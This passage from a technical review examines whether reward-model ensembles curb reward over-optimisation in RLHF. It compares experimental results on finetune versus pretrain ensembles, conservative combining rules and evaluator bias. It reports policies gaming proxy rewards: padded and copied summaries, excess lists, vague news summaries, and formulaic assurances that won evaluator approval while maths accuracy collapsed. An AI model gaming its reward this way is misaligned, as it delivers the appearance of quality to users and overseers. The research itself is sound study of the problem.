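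The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold reward model determined which was better. To imitate disagreement among human annotators, the researchers made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

Every ensemble member started from the same pretrained model and trained on the full dataset. The members differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. The results therefore apply to finetune ensembles and do not show what bootstrap samples would add.

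### Best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n, the researchers drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. With ensemble members of 44 million parameters each and correct labels, the mean, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty all reached a final gold score about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, the gain was about 75%. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean over-optimised with flipped labels.

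These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. Coste and colleagues also reported win rates, which do not depend on it. A win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's, so 50% means no improvement. The win rates below are for flipped labels.

| Search method | Size of each member | Mean | Variance penalty |
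|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

Under best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the improvement, and penalising disagreement adds only 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The penalty adds more under PPO, about 7 to 8 points. With 44-million-parameter members, averaging led to over-optimisation but had nearly the same win rate as the variance penalty. A win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse a response is, so a few very bad responses could lower the average gold score while hardly changing the win rate.

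The results with correct labels provide little evidence about preventing over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing over-optimisation with best-of-n unless they flipped labels, because they lacked the compute for a larger n. Optimising the ensemble's mean score did not cause over-optimisation with correct labels either. The 30% gain in that condition probably comes from more accurate scores, since there was little over-optimisation to prevent.

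Among the single reward models, the one with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were. Developers therefore could not have used accuracy on held-out comparisons to tell which model would resist over-optimisation. With an ensemble, they at least do not have to pick one.

### Reinforcement learning

PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. Most PPO runs stayed below a KL divergence of 150, compared with 8.4 for best-of-n, although the researchers calculated KL differently for the two methods. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation and ended with higher gold scores than the mean or a single reward model, but the gold score still declined eventually.

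A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation under either conservative rule, without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which removed a significant part of the improvement. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only made a run settle earlier on the same curve. If that also holds here, the ensemble delayed the decline and the small penalty stopped the policy before it reached that point.

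In their main comparison, the researchers chose each method's KL weight by its final gold score, which developers could not do without knowing the true reward. But the conservative rules matched or beat the average single reward model at every weight tested, and their advantage was largest when the weight was small.

The researchers also extended some runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, with flipped labels and a KL weight of 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best values, and the researchers concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. That conclusion is too strong, because further steps barely change a policy that has nearly maximised the penalised reward, so a longer run does not necessarily apply more optimisation pressure. The test shows that combining an ensemble with a KL penalty is stable at this KL weight.

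Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during PPO. With flipped labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores rose to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimised the mean score, but by only about 20% when the objective included a variance penalty with a weight of 0.1. With correct labels, the variance started lower and nearly tripled when the policy optimised the mean.

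Optimising the mean increased disagreement among the members, even though that objective does not include disagreement, as would be expected if the search were exploiting errors specific to some of them. The small rise under the variance penalty is less informative because PPO was directly minimising the variance, which a policy can do by finding responses that all members overrate equally.

Four members did noticeably better than three, while five did about as well as four. This cutoff is sharper than the variance formula for averages predicts. If the members' individual errors are independent, a fourth member reduces their contribution to the error variance by 25%, and a fifth reduces it by another 20%. The fifth member may have failed to help by chance, or because shared errors already dominated. The weight of the variance penalty mattered little within a reasonable range.

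### Errors that random flips leave out

Random flips are an unusually easy kind of labelling error for an ensemble. Suppose a fraction p of the original labels for some type of pair favour response A. After 25% of all labels have been flipped, the fraction becomes

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

The preference probability with noise is above one half exactly when p is, so the noise makes preferences look weaker but does not reverse them. With enough data, a reward model still learns the correct ranking. But a consistent bias among annotators, such as a preference for long answers, can reverse the majority for some pairs.

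The five members also trained on the same flipped labels, so they must share some of the resulting error. But the variance at the start of PPO was much higher with flipped labels than without them. The members evidently fitted the noise in different ways, so averaging could reduce its effect and the penalties could detect it. The experiment did not use bootstrap samples, which might have helped more here than in most settings because each member would have missed about 37% of the flipped labels.

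Using a gold reward model removes another source of error shared by the ensemble members. If the gold model favours long answers regardless of their quality, that preference counts as correct in the experiment, so the labels contain no systematic error that all the members could learn.

The ensemble members may still share some errors, because they start from the same pretrained model and are much smaller than the gold reward model. The decline under the worst-case rule without a KL penalty suggests that they did, since that rule fails mainly when every member overrates the same response.

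The sample answers illustrate what small reward models may miss. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty didn't repeat itself but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, and the worst-case policy placed it 43 miles away. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. Coste and colleagues considered the conservative methods' answers strong. A reward model with 44 million parameters probably cannot detect an error in such a distance, and if so, there is no reason to expect five of them to disagree about it. The policy trained with the variance penalty also gave a repetitive answer to another prompt, which asked for an analogy for cloud computing.

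### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Five separate reward models need five times the memory of one, which is a serious drawback when each has billions of parameters. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested a design that needs less memory. In their reward model, one language model turns a response into a list of features, and three separate last layers, or heads, each compute a score from them. The reward is the lowest of the three scores. Each additional head adds only a few thousand parameters to a model with 1.3 billion.

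One experiment tested a three-headed reward model on the same kind of instructions that Coste and colleagues used, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and three random seeds. PPO on a single reward model over-optimised. The three-headed model avoided most of the decline in gold score and reached about the same score as an ensemble of three separate models. It needed only one pass over the training data, while the members of the ensemble had three.

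This result is surprising because three linear heads on the same features can disagree in at most two directions of feature space. They also train on the same comparisons with the same loss, which pushes them towards the same weights. The single training pass may have helped keep the heads different by ending before they converged. It also means that the two ensembles differed in training time as well as design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing features.

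Equal performance could mean that the heads are surprisingly diverse, or that the separate models were not very diverse either. All three separate models also started from one pretrained model. The gold reward model came from the same family of language models as the proxies, so flaws they all inherited from similar pretraining may not have counted as errors. Ahmed and colleagues limited their ensembles to three members, saying that earlier work had found no benefit from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from adding a fourth.

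*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* proposes another way to save memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional matrices, so ensemble members can share the frozen network and each have their own matrices. To keep the members' matrices from becoming too similar, training also maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrices combined. For two members whose updates are vectors of length 1, the nuclear norm is 1.41 if the vectors are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular.

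This method creates diversity without separate pretraining runs, but the nuclear norm contains no information about which responses the members score wrongly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also use ensembles. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on different parts of the data and treats each as a reward model. A policy's implicit score for a response is proportional to the logarithm of the response's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the initial policy. To give the scores a common zero, the method subtracts each policy's average score on responses to the same prompt that were not in its training data. It then applies the worst-case rule, which yields the policy that would maximise the lowest score under a KL penalty, without developers having to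 search for it explicitly.

### Arithmetic answers as the true reward

A task with checkable answers avoids the biases of a gold reward model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five learned judges from three model families scored them. The true reward was 1 if the final number was correct and 0 otherwise.

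On 120 test problems, the best single judge selected a correct answer 9 times, the mean of all five judges 12 times, and the worst-case rule and an uncertainty penalty 13 times each. The conservative rules thus beat the mean by one problem, which is well within chance. However, the ensemble beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the selected answer's score overstated its quality.

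The test has little power to separate the rules, because only 3% of the answers were correct and 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among their 32. Best-of-32 is also a weak search, at about 2.5 nats, so the conservative rules had less over-optimisation to prevent than in the 2023 experiments. As with the earlier best-of-n win rates, most of the measurable benefit came from averaging.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that random errors in a learned stand-in for the true reward can mislead because they look exactly like an error that all judges share. If the stand-in has random errors of its own with variance τ², subtracting its score from every judge's score adds τ² to the variance of each judge's apparent error and to the covariance between any two judges' apparent errors, but doesn't change how much the judges disagree. In a separate test against a held-out learned judge, they estimated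 that a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones, but some of that apparent overlap could come from the held-out judge's own errors.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, used the same maths problems to study a different kind of caution. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three strengths of the penalty for leaving the initial policy (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning, using the mean score of three reward models as the reward. Each was a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a bootstrap sample of general preference data. The researchers measured disagreement among the reward models but did not penalise it.

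They claim that a more conservative first stage leads to more over-optimisation in the second. They divide the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their values at the start of the run, subtract the second ratio from the first, and add up the difference over time whenever it is positive. This total was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for the three values of β.

The evidence for the claim is thin. A perfect rank correlation across three settings proves little, because three numbers in random order are increasing one time in six. β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies. The reward models learned from general preferences, but the test was arithmetic, so a high score was unlikely to track correct answers closely.

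The measure is also a problem. The difference was negative for most of the training, meaning that accuracy had risen more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values, but the total excludes these periods. At the lowest β the difference fell to −3 million. This could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by a constant of about 0.00000012, turning an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. The totals are hard to compare because they depend so strongly on each run's first batch.

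Sahoo and colleagues propose that a larger β lowers the policy's entropy, which makes its responses less varied and easier to push into areas where the reward models disagree. Their data support this poorly. Entropy was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three policies, and it rose slightly in the most conservative one during the second stage. The proof in the appendix also shows entropy rising with β, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to establish.

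The standard deviation of the three ensemble members' scores averaged 1.80 at the lowest β, 2.03 at the middle β and 2.09 at the highest. Between the middle and highest β, disagreement rose by only 3% while the measured damage more than tripled. If the damage figures are meaningful at all, disagreement was a poor guide to the size of the damage. The experiment did not test whether penalising disagreement would have helped.

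### Traps in a grid world

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, from April 2026, does test a penalty, but in much simpler environments and with an ensemble of Q-functions in place of reward models. An agent moves through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. On the way there are traps that give 4 points of proxy reward but count against the agent in the true reward. The method ranks actions by

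average value / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂)),

where σ₁ is the standard deviation across five Q-functions and σ₂ is the standard deviation across three simulated annotators. The experiments used λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5.

On a 6 × 6 grid, ordinary Q-learning made 16.2 trap visits and the full method made about 0. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, the full method made 93.6% fewer visits than a deep Q-network. However, an agent can avoid traps without completing the task. On the small grid, the full method's true return was −4.0, better than the −19.8 of ordinary Q-learning. An agent would get the same −4.0 by using up all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each, without reaching the trap or the goal.

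Dividing by uncertainty also wrongly raises an action's score when its average value is negative. For example, an action with an average value of −4 and a denominator of 2 gets a score of −2. The paper's guarantees about the formula assume that average values are not negative.

Further tests used simulated robots, where the true reward is less clear. For a walking robot, the paper treats a return of 110 as proper walking, a threshold that came from a separate policy trained to move smoothly. Standard methods reached returns of about 350, which the paper treats as exploitation. The new method stayed near 110, but a robot that had learned less could also have a return near that level.

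The simulated annotators made the grid task easier. One of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so high annotator disagreement was practically a label for the traps. Without this signal, the Q-functions' disagreement still reduced trap visits on the small grid from 16.2 to 4. It is not obvious why this worked, because all five Q-functions learned from the same proxy reward, which gave 4 points for every visit to a trap. With enough visits, they should all converge on the same excessive value, and their disagreement would disappear while the error remained.

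## Experiments on human preferences, and the flaws every member rewarded

Human labels can contain systematic biases that the simulated labels lacked, and they provide no exact true reward to measure against. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels in a 2023 paper, revised in 2024. They compared ensembles with and without separate pretraining runs and examined what the optimised policies wrote.

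### Fifteen pretrained models

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained fifteen models of Google's T5 family from scratch, five each with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of the web-text corpus they read, since no run got through all of it.

The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They combined these into finetune and pretrain ensembles of five members each.

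The first task was summarising Reddit posts, using the comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. The second was helpful dialogue, using comparisons of assistant replies published by Bai and colleagues in 2022. The third was summarising news articles, with reward models that scored each summary for factual consistency with its article. These reward models were trained on graded examples rather than comparisons. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 for both summarisation tasks and a small version of PaLM 2, a later Google model, for dialogue.

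Best-of-n sampling chose from up to 64 Reddit summaries or 32 replies, which keeps the KL divergence from the original policy to at most about 3.2 or 2.5 nats respectively. For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalty weights.

### Equal accuracy, different winners

On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the reward models averaged 65.8% accuracy at the smallest size, 69.3% at the middle size and 71.4% at the largest. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy. To see whether they also agreed on optimised outputs, Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored that summary with the others.

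The table shows how much higher the chosen summary scored than a randomly drawn one. The percentages are shares of the gain as measured by the selecting model's own scores.

| Size | Selecting model | Models with the same pretraining | Models with other pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 (94%) | 1.11 (80%) |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 (92%) | 1.56 (74%) |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

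Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining confirmed about nine tenths of the gain, and models from other pretraining runs confirmed about three quarters. A finetune ensemble therefore misses most of the overestimate that a separately pretrained model can detect. Even three quarters may be too high, because all the models learned from the same labels. The gap between the selecting model's score and that of the separately pretrained models also widened with more search, from 0.15 with two draws to 0.53 with 64 at the largest size.

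The models also often ranked different summaries first. At the smallest size, two models with the same pretraining agreed on the best of 64 summaries in 59% of cases, against 30% for models with different pretraining. At the largest size, the figures were 43% and 26%. Fine-tuning seeds therefore produced more variety in larger models, while agreement between separately pretrained models fell only slightly. The gap between the two figures also narrowed on the dialogue task. If the trend continues, separate pretraining may matter less for today's much larger reward models, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate from confidently.

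Disagreement between the reward models increased during reinforcement learning, as a limit based on disagreement requires. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, most steeply under a weak KL penalty, and was lower for models from different pretraining runs.

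### What the ensembles gained

The experiment used two automatic evaluators in place of human judges. One was a reward model built on the largest T5 and trained on the same data as the ensembles. It was more accurate than any of their members, at 79.5% on Reddit summaries. The other was a large PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those data. The researchers prompted it to choose the better of two responses, showed them in both orders to cancel any position bias, and took the majority of eight answers per order.

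The next table gives best-of-n win rates against the initial policy, in per cent, according to the T5 evaluator. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Task | Size of each member | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
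| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Pretrain ensembles did best in every row of the table. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, the finetune ensemble gained 2.0 points over a single model and the pretrain ensemble gained 4.7. A single larger reward model is a strong alternative, however. Five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) did about as well on summaries as one model with 3 billion, and slightly better in dialogue.

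Penalising disagreement added almost nothing to these gains. With the largest pretrain ensemble on Reddit summaries, the mean reached 90.0%, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, and the worst-case rule 88.3%. The stricter rules beat the mean only with small members on summaries, where the mean minus one standard deviation reached 73.1% against 72.1% for the mean. Most of the benefit came from averaging, as in the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues.

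PaLM 2 judged only the largest models. Its ratings confirmed that single reward models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble also scored significantly higher than the finetune ensemble on Reddit summaries, but the two did not differ significantly in dialogue.

### Where the score still fell

PPO moved the policies much further than best-of-n did, and some policies got worse even by the T5 evaluator's scores. The table gives the evaluator's average scores for Reddit summaries, again with the mean as the combining rule. A lower KL weight allows more optimisation.

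| Size of each member | KL weight | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
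| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

At the smallest size, scores for the single model, the finetune ensemble and the pretrain ensemble all declined when the KL weight fell from 0.03 to 0.01. The first two ended below −0.96, the score of policies trained with a KL weight of 0.5, so the additional optimisation left them worse off overall. At the middle size, only the pretrain ensemble kept improving. At the largest size, no scores declined, and the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same. However, equal KL weights don't imply equal KL divergence. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted scores against KL divergence, pretrain ensembles had the better trade-off between the two.

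In dialogue, the single model's score fell at every model size once the KL weight was low enough. At the smallest size, lowering the weight from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the single model's score from 1.03 to −0.35, the finetune ensemble's from 1.50 to 0.04 and the pretrain ensemble's from 1.75 to 1.22. Ensembles of larger models kept improving as the weight was lowered across the range tested.

In these declining runs, where a penalty for disagreement should have helped most, it helped only the finetune ensembles. In dialogue with the smallest members and a KL weight of 0.025, subtracting one standard deviation raised the finetune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. Reddit summaries at a KL weight of 0.01 showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Some of this may be noise between training runs, but the results don't support the idea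 that disagreement is more useful in the more diverse ensemble.

### An evaluator that shares the errors

PaLM 2's judgements revealed more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator's scores did. PaLM 2 judged only the runs with the largest reward models. In those runs, the T5 evaluator's scores for ensembles had kept rising, but the win rates based on PaLM 2's judgements fell as KL increased. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate how well a policy is doing.

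An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble makes the members' shared error look smaller than it is. Suppose a padded summary has a true reward of 2, the ensemble's average score for it is 5, and an evaluator with the same learned bias towards length scores it 4.5. The ensemble is wrong by 3 points, but comparing its score with the evaluator's shows an error of only 0.5. Afrin and Shihab analysed the opposite case, in which the evaluator's errors are independent of the ensemble's and make the shared error look larger than it is.

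Splitting the data does not fully solve this problem. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their comparisons, optimised a policy against one and tested it with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this made the test understate the over-optimisation.

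A less closely related evaluator is not necessarily more accurate either. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out learned evaluators from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two weakly tended towards opposite preferences. The choice of evaluator could therefore change which responses appear over-optimised, and we cannot tell from the ensemble's scores which evaluator is right.

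PaLM 2, which judged the optimised outputs, may have had its own biases. Eisenstein and colleagues did not collect new human judgements of these outputs, and relied on earlier work in which a prompted model's verdicts correlated well with human ones. Their evidence about human preferences therefore comes from the human labels used in training, while the reported gains were measured by automatic evaluation.

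### Five flaws in the outputs

The researchers also looked for ways optimised outputs differed sharply from both the initial policy's outputs and the labelled data. They found five such flaws, all in policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models. For each, they compared a policy trained on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble with policies trained on the ensemble's individual members.

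In dialogue, training made the policy use lists much more often. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data contained a list. After training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's replies did, and the share was about as high after training with each of three of the five members alone.

Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied more from their posts. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post also doubled. Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the optimised summaries were far longer and copied far more than the summaries labellers had typically preferred.

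Training for factual consistency instead produced shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, and this happened with every member. A short summary without figures makes few claims that the article could contradict, so it can score well while giving the reader little information. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and separate pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect all the reward models favoured the same simple strategy.

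The T5 evaluator's scores did not reveal the changes in Reddit summaries. The researchers measured length and copying at a KL weight of 0.01, where the 770-million-parameter pretrain ensemble got its highest T5 score of the five weights tested, 2.04. Some of the increase in length may have been worthwhile, since a longer summary can be better. But an evaluator that learned the labellers' mild preference for length is poorly suited to detecting when a summary has become too long.

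The worst-case rule might have helped with lists. Only three members reached the 50% level on their own, so the other two presumably rewarded lists less, and this rule would have given their scores more influence. The published curves cover only the mean. For the other four flaws, the policies trained on individual members all moved in the same direction, so a method that relies on disagreement would have little to detect.

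Later experiments show how easily a reward model can learn to prefer lists. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes adding false labels to a clean preference dataset, so that in 1.4% of the training pairs the label favoured a response only because it was formatted as a list. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on this data preferred lists 92.5% of the time. The false pairs were unusually clear evidence, since the two responses differed only in formatting. Still, such a weak tendency in the labels would be hard to see in overall statistics such as the 8% in Eisenstein and colleagues' data.

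Reward models from 2025 still favoured longer responses more than people did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) puts this bias at 60.1% for reward models and 33.7% for humans. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

Some newer reward models err in the other direction and favour concise answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. They gave each model a wrong answer and a correct answer to a maths problem, with the correct answer either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477). An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for verbosity, picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

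An ensemble of old and new models would therefore disagree about length, but not in the same way about confidence. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated bluntly to the same answer introduced with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer contained such an admission, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Three of the five came from one training pipeline, so the five are not independent cases, although they used different base models.

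### Why the simulated results looked better

Coste and colleagues had concluded that conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty practically eliminate over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. Differences between the studies in labels, evaluators and training length probably all contributed.

The labelling errors in the simulation were randomly flipped labels. Human labels can also consistently favour a surface feature, such as length. Every ensemble member learns this preference, and a policy can then take it to an extreme.

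The T5 evaluator shared training data with the ensembles, which should have made the ensembles look better than they were, but it still recorded declines. A harsher evaluator therefore cannot fully explain the declines. PaLM 2 showed further declines that the T5 evaluator had missed. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the text itself, where doubled summaries are easy to notice even when the scores look good.

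Coste and colleagues mostly trained for 3,000 steps and tracked the gold score as KL grew within each run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL weight. They argue that a policy midway through a run may not yet have found the highest proxy reward available at its current KL, so a curve traced during training can understate how far the policy could exploit the reward model. The setups differed, so the step counts are not directly comparable, and Coste and colleagues extended some runs to 10,000 steps without a decline in the gold score.

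The two sets of results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Without a KL penalty, the ensembles' performance in the simulated experiments also declined eventually. In both sets of experiments, ensembles improved on single models, and small reward models were the easiest to exploit. Coste and colleagues tested only finetune ensembles, so they did not provide a second measurement of the benefit of separate pretraining.

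### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the fifteen-model design with current language models, and pretraining several large models only to vary the seed would be very expensive. Developers mostly choose cheaper designs that share one pretrained model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a base, so a single pass returns all ten scores. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its Gemma 3 models partly with weight-averaged reward models, which merge several fine-tuned networks into one by averaging their weights. A merged network keeps some of the benefit of averaging, but it returns only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues note that earlier work on such efficient methods covered only finetune ensembles.

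More recent work does support the claim that pretraining shapes a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open language models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of preference data from the same source. Ensemble members from different families should therefore disagree more than members that share a base model, although members that disagree about values may still agree about padding or lists.

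Averaging has also had mixed results. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model after each round of optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that averaging reward models brought no significant gain over using only the latest one. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than either.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for disagreement in *Judging the Judges*. Their rewards came from judges, which were language models prompted to rate each answer against criteria written for the question. For each question, a 4-billion-parameter policy generated eight answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If two judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than a threshold, the method replaced the answer's reward with the group average,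 so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, a policy trained on a DeepSeek judge scored 0.338 and one trained on a Gemini judge scored 0.296. Training on the mean of the two judges' ratings gave 0.307, lower than DeepSeek alone. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, using the same filter and giving more weight to whichever judge's rating was more certain, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

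These gains are uncertain. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the DeepSeek–Gemini pair scored 0.314 without the filter, 0.273 when the filter removed 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. Removing 2% of answers is unlikely to lower the score by four points by itself, so chance differences between training runs may be about as large as the reported benefit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Liu and colleagues ran training five times for each method. Their best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not significant.

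GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and was also one of the judges used in training. Liu and colleagues therefore had a model from another family regrade the answers, and their best ensemble still came first. This makes the result less likely to depend on one judge's preferences, but all the judges could still share an error.

The judges probably shared the error of favouring long answers. The policy's medical answers averaged 1,610 characters before training, and between 3,016 and 4,742 after training on any one of four judges from three companies. A length penalty cut the answers of the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini from 3,869 characters to 1,815 while its score rose from 0.296 to 0.314, so the extra length was not needed for a good score. A filter that discards answers on which two judges disagree cannot remove long answers that both judges like. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that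 biases common to the judges remain, and warn that the filter may discard an answer in which only one judge has spotted a safety problem.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained for longer and had a true reward for comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve grade-school maths problems. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, with repeated answers and empty assurances that the conclusion was the only logical one.

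Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy model and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. With this method, one low probability reduces the reward more than it would in an ordinary mean. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary mean is about 0.75, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of about 0.31.

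The four-model reward was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy again learned reasoning templates that most of the evaluators rewarded even though the solutions were wrong. These evaluators were prompted language models that had not been trained on preference data, so the result does not directly apply to reward models. But they came from four developers and were pretrained separately, so they varied more than models that differ only in random seed.

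## Why ensemble members make the same mistakes

Members of an ordinary reward model ensemble have much more in common than the four evaluators that Rentschler and Roberts combined. They learn from the same comparisons, usually start from the same pretrained model, and share an architecture and a training method. Any of these can cause every member to make the same mistake.

### Labels that favour a surface feature

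Suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The two responses should get equal scores, but Bradley-Terry training fits a difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If each member trains on its own bootstrap sample of n such pairs, the members' estimates of this difference have a standard deviation of about

1/√(0.24n).

The standard deviation across members is 0.20 with 100 pairs and 0.02 with 10,000. The error stays at 0.41, which is about 2 standard deviations with 100 pairs and about 20 with 10,000. More labels of the same kind therefore make the members agree more closely on the wrong value. The same calculation applies if labellers favour confident or flattering answers.

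Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how a preference for length passes from labels to reward models. They used three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by user votes (Stack), and dialogues in which a language model wrote one deliberately good reply and one deliberately bad one (RLCD). They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each, then scored sets of eight responses to the same prompt and calculated the correlation between score and length. They also trained reward models on balanced data, which they made by removing pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length.

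| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The preference labels in WebGPT favoured longer answers less than those in RLCD or Stack did, but the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated most closely with length. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But when Singhal and colleagues optimised a policy against the WebGPT reward model, only 2% of the gain in proxy reward remained once they compared responses of similar length. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack.

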